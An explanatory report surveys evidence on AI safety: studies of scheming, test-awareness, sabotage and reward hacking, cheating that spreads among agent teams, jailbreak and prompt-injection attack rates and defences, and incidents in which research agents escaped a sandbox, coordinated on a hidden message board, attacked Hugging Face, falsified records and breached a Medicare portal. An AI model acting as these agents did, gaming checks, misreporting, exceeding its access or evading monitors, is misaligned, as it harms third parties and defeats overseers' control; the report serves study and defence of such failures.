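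Open disobedience was much more common. Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and reported this to the team. A model that reports what it did is easier to correct than one that conceals it, but people still can't rely on it to follow decisions that conflict with its aims. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these numbers, because they refined the scenario on only some of the models, and a different scenario might have brought out equally bad behaviour in the others.

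### Broader audits

In automated audits, AI models stage and grade many scenarios, so developers can't pass by training on just one. Leike reports that Sonnet 4.5 did much better in Anthropic's audits than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, and that Opus 4.5 did better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. One lucky training run can't explain improvement at three companies, though rising capabilities may explain part of it.

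Barak likewise writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable. He thinks the best news may be that models don't show very significant scheming or collusion, which lets developers use models to monitor other models.

OpenAI has also tried to teach good behaviour broadly instead of fixing one fault at a time. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios, rewarding beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including in fields the training had not covered, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. These results come from the company that built the models, but like Anthropic's advice data, they are evidence that alignment training can generalise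 beyond its own examples.

### Covert actions and awareness of tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which tested a way to stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about a written rule against covert action before acting. Across 26 tests that differed from the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

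The models often recognised that someone was testing their alignment, and they took fewer covert actions when they did. The thirtyfold reduction on unfamiliar tests is therefore weaker evidence that the fix works than it would normally be. One trained model, answering a questionnaire about seeking power, reasoned that the survey was meant to show whether it was safe and that it wanted to pass, so it would probably need to choose the options that gave it the least power. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) confirms that awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment test results.

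The size of this effect probably varies. Leike thinks it is small at Anthropic but says he can't speak for other companies. In 12 of 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so its suspicion had no clear effect, though the sample is tiny.

Suspicion of a test is a symptom of a more general problem. A model might be honest because its developers want honesty, or because it believes that whatever is scoring it rewards honesty. The two look identical as long as the scoring is right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart:

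1. They made two copies of a model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader, the automatic process that scores the model, rewards finishing a task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained the other copy on documents that reversed the two preferences.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

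They then compared how often each copy broke its promise:

grader gap = rate when the grader rewards finishing − rate when the grader rewards honesty.

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader against its developers' wishes. The researchers used training because a model may treat a preference written in its instructions as a trap. The rates were 40% and 24% for an early version of o3, a gap of 16 percentage points, and 87% and 9% for a version from late in its reinforcement learning, a gap of 78 points. When someone asked a late version for a random odd number, it noticed a stray line indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers, and answered 4.

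These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how the released model behaves. But it shows that training for capabilities can produce a model whose honesty depends on who it thinks is grading it. Such a model could do well on honesty tests and still lie where it believed nobody was grading it for honesty. Further training might only teach it more about what graders check. Højmark and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2025 training against covert actions carried over less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

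Nobody knows how common this is in released models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same researchers, cites Anthropic's detection of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, though a model can be aware of a grader without obeying it. Still, the o3 result is a good reason to discount falls in misbehaviour that developers have measured only on tests a model could recognise.

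### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to cheat on coding exercises can become worse in unrelated ways. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They trained a model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks it could pass by cheating, and tested successive versions of it. The tests included ordinary questions, scenarios that offered a chance to blackmail someone, and a realistic coding job that the model could sabotage.

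Misbehaviour rose on all the tests at about the time the model learned to cheat, which the researchers defined as cheating successfully in more than 2% of attempts. It didn't rise in training runs where the model never learned to cheat. Some versions tried to sabotage the researchers' work on preventing cheating. Ordinary safety training, based on conversations, made the model behave well in conversation but not when it acted as an agent. The same gap in safety training had allowed blackmail.

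*Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) identifies three remedies. Developers can prevent the model from cheating, make its safety training more varied, or add a line to the training instructions saying that cheating is acceptable. The last remedy reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model still cheated almost every time. The researchers suspect that a model learns from human writing that cheats tend to be bad in other ways too, and that permission to cheat breaks this association. In an annotated copy of the paper, a commenter objects that a fix which depends on the wording of a prompt is no fix. That is too harsh, because the remedy prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, though the cheating itself did remain.

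The released versions of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 showed no misbehaviour on these tests. Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on coding tests, so cheating doesn't always lead to other misbehaviour. But Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time in Anthropic's later experiments on blackmail, sabotage and framing, so a score of zero on one set of scenarios is evidently weak evidence about behaviour in others.

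Cheating can also spread from trivial tasks to serious ones. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a collection of 8,993 tasks in which the harm done by cheating ranged from minor to serious. After training on examples of minor cheating, models also cheated much more often on the serious tasks. A developer who prevents minor cheating during training may therefore prevent worse behaviour elsewhere, which would make small fixes more valuable than they appear.

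### Flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had not tested specifically for flattery before release. When it launched GPT-5 that August, it reported that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them.

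Other companies have not eliminated flattery either. The security company Gray Swan tests many developers' models, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from November 2026, a flattery score of 17.0%. This score is not comparable with OpenAI's figure, which comes from a different test.

Competition is less likely to fix flattery than most other failures. A customer who catches a coding agent cheating has a reason to switch to another, but many people enjoy being flattered, and their feedback was part of what caused the faulty update to GPT-4o.

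### Large differences between companies

The tracker also shows how unevenly companies have dealt with cheating. Its reward-hacking test puts 20 models through 25 ordinary tasks on which an agent can take a dishonest shortcut. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a task five times and found these rates:

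| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. The range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its difference from GPT-6.2 Astra could be partly chance, but the difference between 4% and 51% is too large for that. At least two companies can build highly capable agents that seldom cheat on these tasks. This is good evidence that researchers can fix today's failures, and equally good evidence that a fix at one company doesn't reach every other company's customers.

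The results don't show why some models do so badly. Their developers may lack the methods, have tried them without success, or have had other priorities. Google's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Opus 5, so some of the variation is between models from the same company. A disclosure law might help customers avoid the worst models. A common standard would help more if developers already know how to meet it.

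The worst models can account for most cheating even if few people use them. If models that cheat half the time handled 10% of agent tasks, and models that cheat 1% of the time handled the rest, the first group would account for about 85% of all cheating.

A model with a low rate on Gray Swan's tasks may still cheat elsewhere. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) that models cheated in all of its tests of what they can do. In its cybersecurity tests, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Those tests included GPT-5.4, which is older than the models at the top of Gray Swan's table, so they don't contradict its results. Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it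 is, which complicates any law that sets limits by capability.

### Cheating in teams

Most of these tests examine one agent at a time, while companies increasingly have agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether they pick up cheating from one another. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. Agents could cheat by finding a way to pass the faulty test instead of failing or reporting it, as an honest agent would.

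Most of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's work. Among agents who saw in the record a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Agents treated acceptance partly as permission, but they also copied cheats that had failed to win approval. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. The reviewer had done its job almost perfectly, but the rejected work still showed other agents how to pass. Vaid tried several other countermeasures:

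| Countermeasure | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| One warning from an honest agent, with no acceptance shown | 76% | 15% |
| Two warnings, with no acceptance shown | 76% | 3% |
| Warnings in networks of 256 agents | 30% | 12% |

After one warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet marked the cheat as accepted, but 82% cheated if it already had. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents reverse an acceptance. A company could do both without retraining its models or delaying new ones.

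The cheating didn't always last. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

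Some models, including Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. Opus 5.5 also reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, from 17% to 58%. These results reverse the order in Gray Swan's table, where OpenAI's newer models do best. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. So a company's good result on one test of cheating doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

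Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the 94% rate is not an estimate for working teams of agents. But Google DeepMind has seen cheating arise without a planted example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that worked on mathematical proofs and shared their results in a library. One agent found a flaw in the automatic checker, and others picked up the false proofs from the library. In one run the group "solved" its last 34 problems in 27 minutes, according to the technology site tbreak. About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, for example by warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

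These results complicate Barak's good news about using models to monitor each other. The whistleblowers and Vaid's reviewer noticed the cheating, so monitoring partly worked. But the arrangement around it failed, because it left the cheats in view and gave the honest agents no power. The results also support Barak's call for more research on large groups of agents, a problem that attracted little attention until companies began to use such groups.

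### Graders and rare failures

Faisal points out that developers produce most of the public evidence on the safety of their own models. They know the models best, and Anthropic has published several results that embarrassed the company. But a developer chooses which tests to run, when to stop looking and what to publish. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so they stay out of training data. It pays for its public tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers, so it isn't wholly independent of them.

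The grader is often another AI model, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of transcripts. Such a grader can raise false alarms and miss real cheating. In Vaid's first experiment, 22% of the cases that an automatic detector flagged as cheating were false alarms, and Vaid had to revise the detector. The US standards agency NIST had people check every case of successful cheating that its review tool found, but acknowledges that the tool may have missed others. Missed cases are more dangerous than false alarms when a developer uses the grader in training, because the model can learn to cheat in ways the grader doesn't detect.

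Even a perfect grader can't count failures that never occur during the test. Twenty runs without a failure are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as 14%. Two hundred clean runs lower that limit to 1.5%, and about 30,000 lower it to one in 10,000. At that rate, a company whose agents carried out a million tasks a day would still see 100 failures a day. That might be tolerable if the failures were flattery, but not if the agents had access to a hospital's computers.

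Long tasks make the problem worse. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each step, and the steps are independent, it has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 1,000 steps. Some failures may also appear only late in a project, after an agent has had time to gain access, accumulate notes or form plans, so a short test could miss them. Hubinger worries about this kind of failure in models trained to run companies. With more funding, researchers can run many long trials at once, but a six-month trial still takes six months unless a simulation can stand in for the real project.

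## Laboratory tests on attacks and false answers

If a developer cuts an agent's cheating rate by 99%, customers see about 99% less cheating on similar tasks. Blocking 99% of attacks gives much less protection, because an attacker who fails can try again. Small chances add up over repeated attempts, as they do over the steps of a long task. If each of 100 independent jailbreak attempts has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

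1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The share of attacks that a defence blocks is therefore a poor measure of its strength. A better measure is the effort that a successful attack takes:

average cost of a success = cost of one attempt / chance of success per attempt

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average. A defence that lowers the chance to 0.1% raises the average to 1,000. Developers can also make each attempt take more effort, for example by banning accounts that send suspicious requests.

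Attackers also learn from their failures, but many safety tests use a fixed list of known attacks. Adaptive attackers have beaten many published defences. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that adaptive attacks sometimes worked on both models, even though fixed disguises almost never did.

### Filters against jailbreaks

Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic also uses classifiers, which are separate AI models that check conversations for forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from written rules about what a model may and may not explain, for instance about chemical weapons. They had a language model write examples of allowed and forbidden content, then used them to train one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. The second classifier scores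 an answer as the model writes it, so it can stop a dangerous answer partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on the great majority of dangerous questions in a field. The attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They extracted some harmful information, but nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

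The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests for a commercial product. The researchers then built a more practical version, which refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and needed 23.7% more computing power. The attackers' 3,000 hours of attempts are better evidence of security than the automated tests, but they were made against the prototype.

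A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a version of the defence that needs much less computing. A simple check of the protected model's internal activity picks out the suspicious 5.5% of traffic, and only that traffic goes to a full classifier, which judges each answer together with the question. The researchers ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It flagged 0.05% of requests and used 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation. In about 1,700 hours, attackers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

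The savings are better established than the gain in security. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old one. At the old rate, they would have found between three and four in 198,000 attempts on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that outside experts found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

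Companies under competitive pressure are more likely to adopt cheaper defences. But as models become dangerous in more fields, the filters have to cover more topics, so they catch more harmless requests. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had cybersecurity safeguards that passed some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, and some of those requests were harmless. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05%, because one session can contain many requests.

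Wrong refusals particularly affect biologists and security engineers, whose ordinary work can resemble an attacker's. Anthropic's remedy is to check who is asking. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Fable has strong safeguards and anyone can use it, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos.

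### How much effort a jailbreak takes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to defeat a model's safeguards. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get help with biological misuse from the first model, using a method that was already public. The second model took more than seven hours and required a new method. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

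This progress probably stops many casual attackers. But seven hours is less than a day's work for one expert, and AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that AISI's team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Developers usually protect models better against biological misuse than against other kinds, so the six-hour result doesn't mean that defences had stopped improving.

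Attacks can also become easier without any change in the defence. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once automated, an attack that used to take an expert all day may need little more than computing power.

Some developers protect their models much better than others. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, compared developers' protections by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimates assume that the attacker uses a toolkit FAR.AI built, which automatically combines known jailbreak techniques.

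| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; over $14,000 |

FAR.AI found that every weakness belonged to a known class of attack with existing defences. The weaker models therefore needed only precautions that other companies had already taken, not a scientific breakthrough. This is good evidence for a common standard, because an attacker who fails with one model can try another. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard based on defences already in use. Governments could require their suppliers to meet it.

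Passing such a standard would not prove that a model is secure. FAR.AI tested only some of the possible attacks and warns that a skilled attacker could find many more jailbreaks than its toolkit did. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had resisted FAR.AI's attacks.

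Safeguards are even less effective on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users can switch off the monitoring and cheaply train away the refusals, and the developer can't repair copies that people already have. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI reported in October 2026 that this works for open-weight protein models, but that further training may undo it.

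A defence can still be useful even if it only delays attackers. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between defenders learning about a dangerous capability and attackers getting cheap access to it. But as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, freely available models soon catch up. In mid-2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber capabilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

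### Prompt injection

How often prompt injection succeeds depends heavily on what the agent is doing. Anthropic publishes success rates in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6, while The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covered an earlier and a later model:

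| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Gray Swan's very strong attacks | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding | 0% after 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6 with extra safeguards | The same | 57.1% after 200 attempts |
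| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | The same | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 | Using a web browser | 0% across 129 scenarios |

Repeated attempts raised the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 from 4.7% to 63%. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have risen to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The actual rates were lower, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others, and an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing a hard one.

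Opus 5's browser result is impressive because web pages are an obvious place to hide instructions. Still, finding no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Some of the improvement may come from the model's greater capability, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Opus 5 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 that is also better at coding and using computers.

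One web page with hidden instructions can also reach many agents at once. If the attack works on 0.1% of a million visiting agents, the attacker controls 1,000 of them after one attempt on each. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* treats a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as still a meaningful risk.

Developers can also limit what a deceived agent can do. Microsoft's FIDES, which PYMNTS mentions, controls how information flows through an agent system instead of relying on the model to detect an attack. For instance, ordinary software might block an agent from sending money when it has just read a stranger's email. Repeated attempts don't weaken such a rule, but it also stops the agent from paying a genuine invoice that arrives by email.

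### False answers

Language models usually make false statements without being attacked. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, attributes these statements to statistical errors that begin in pretraining and to tests that reward guessing. It compares a language model to a student facing a hard exam. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, which is better than admitting ignorance. A developer who wants a high score will therefore train the model to guess every time.

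This scoring can make a less truthful model look better. Imagine that two models take a test of 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Ordinary score | Score if each wrong answer loses three points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | −60 |
| Model B | 58 | 12 | 30 | 58 | 22 |

Model A scores higher under ordinary scoring even though it gives more than three times as many false answers. With the penalty, guessing raises the expected score only if the model has more than a 75% chance of being right, because at exactly 75% the expected gain and loss are equal.

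Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the tests that dominate the leaderboards. They don't think more tests for false statements would solve the problem while the main tests still penalize uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, in which models repair software.

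New scoring rules would cost little, so lack of money is not the main obstacle. A company that trained its model to decline to answer when unsure might fall in the rankings while its competitors' models kept guessing. Test makers could prevent this by changing the rules for everyone at once. Large customers or regulators could also ask companies to report accuracy, error rates and abstention rates (how often a model declines to answer). They would need all three, since a model that always says "I don't know" would make no errors but would be useless.

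*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that a model that only predicts text, and does so well, can be expected to state some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. A product built on such a model could still state falsehoods only rarely, because the developer can train the model to hold back when it is unsure.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Some safety scores might have improved without any safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared safety tests with measures of general capability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores rose closely with both capability and the computing power used in training. For example, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions partly measures whether it knows the facts. The paper uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in general capability as progress in safety.

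A close correlation doesn't prove that capability caused the improvement, because newer models have often had more safety training as well. Users benefit from a more truthful model whatever the reason. But an improvement that comes with capability is not evidence that more safety funding would help. If anything, it is a small argument against a slowdown, which would delay the improvement.

Models don't seem to become more resistant to attack just by becoming more capable. AISI compared models' capability, measured by their GPQA scores, with their results in a public contest in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave. Capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them. It adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack if the model monitoring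 it is weaker.

One contest and one capability test are limited evidence, but FAR.AI's results fit the same pattern. So does Anthropic's September 2026 report that its new Claude Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. *Why Smarter AI May Mean Safer AI* claims that the cure for misalignment required more intelligence. That may be true of blackmail, but it is a poor general rule.

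### Which problems research can solve

Present-day safety problems respond to research in three different ways:

- *Some problems shrink as models become more capable.* These include factual mistakes due to ignorance and actions that result from misunderstanding an instruction. Much of this improvement would probably happen without safety grants, because customers pay for models that know more and understand better.
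- *Some problems shrink when researchers work on them.* Blackmail, covert rule-breaking, cheating and flattery belong here, and so does guessing if developers change how they score it. A fix can last until the developer changes the training or gives the model unfamiliar work, so this is where a research grant most clearly buys a lasting result.
- *Some problems remain contests.* Jailbreaks and prompt injection involve opponents who respond to each defence. Research can make attacks much more expensive, but developers have to keep spending to stay ahead.

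A slowdown would delay more dangerous capabilities and give defenders more time to prepare for them, but it would not end these contests, since attackers would keep working on the models already in use. A law requiring defences that already exist would probably do more to prevent the $58 jailbreak than either a slowdown or another research grant.

Problems can also become, or stop being, contests with an adaptive opponent. Prompt injection might stop being one for agents with strict enough permissions. Deception could become one if models learned to recognise tests and hide their aims, because the model would then be the opponent. A low failure rate on a fixed set of deception tests would then be no more reassuring than blocking a high share of known jailbreaks.

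## What incidents in use show

In tests, the best-behaved models of late 2026 blackmail people, cheat and break rules far less often than their predecessors. It is hard to check this progress against the harm AI does outside the laboratory, because no company publishes how many tasks its models carry out and how many end badly. The public record consists mostly of individual incidents, which show what can go wrong and how well companies respond, but very little about how often things go wrong.

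### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into software and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the trouble came from a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI ran the models with fewer safeguards than its products have, to see what they could do. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

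Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but agents rarely gave up on them. Agents that were stuck discovered that they could leave each other notes in an internal system for installing software, which they then used as a message board. They also used flaws in OpenAI's systems to reach the internet.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments.

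About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues think the agents did this mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the test, and believed that the scorer would also check how they got each flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

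The agents did limited damage, considering how much access they gained:

- On Modal, a cloud computing company, they took control of an application that belonged to one of its customers. They found nothing useful there, but kept it as a base for later attacks.
- At Hugging Face they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data, as well as credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, copied private test data into a public dataset.
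- At OpenAI itself they gained administrator access to a group of research computers. The company reports no effect on customer data or products.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. On 16 July it announced that it had dealt with an attack "different from anything we had handled before" (quoted in Bailey, 2026, *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*). OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. It connected the two events on 20 July and admitted its involvement on 21 July.

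Many of the agents recognised that they were doing something wrong. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and stopped, but resumed when another agent posted "GO". Others refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. In Vaid's later experiments, some agents likewise copied a teammate's cheating while others refused. What the models had learned about good conduct stopped some agents from taking part, but it did not stop the group.

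### Safeguards that OpenAI had but didn't use

OpenAI already had methods that would probably have prevented the attack. After the incident, it measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also used monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag bad intentions on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on this test. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

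These results support the claim that safety research works. They also support the argument for regulation, because a company had a good safeguard but left it off during a dangerous test. A rule requiring companies to monitor their internal tests might have made the company turn it on, which more research funding would not have done. Neither the rule nor the funding would have needed to slow AI much.

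However, OpenAI made both estimates with hindsight, and a monitor can look better on an incident its makers have already studied. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. The changes were small and meant to fool a scorer, but developers rely on the same kind of records to find out what an agent did.

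The company also missed warnings. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and by the end of that month an internal team had seen both the messages and the forbidden internet access. The people who dealt with an outage in early July did not know the significance of these findings. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the tests. Agents had a new board running by 8 July.

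OpenAI found that complicated cheating and forbidden communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training rewarded some of the cheating. Reducing reward hacking in one model therefore doesn't protect people from the next one if training teaches that model to cheat again.

OpenAI responded with a small slowdown of its own. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, moved staff to security and alignment, and tested its defences. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It also began requiring monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in tests or reinforcement learning. Staff who receive a severe alert must now stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company used the delay for safety work, but nobody outside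 it can say how much risk the delay removed.

The outside investigation had limits too. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI itself and the company's planned fixes. They had far too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about whether companies will invite them.

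### Companies often find incidents late

The Hugging Face attack became public within days. Other incidents took much longer to come to light:

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer found it |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to a real system | January | August |
| An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August |
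| An OpenAI agent spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19–20 July |

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, and the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In its written reasoning, the agent questioned several times whether this was ethical. The AI model grading the work did not consistently object and marked some of the answers correct. In another case the grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found.

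The Medicare breach shows how long it can take for a government to learn of an incident after the company has found it. An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then hacked into a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but waited until 10 September to email an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

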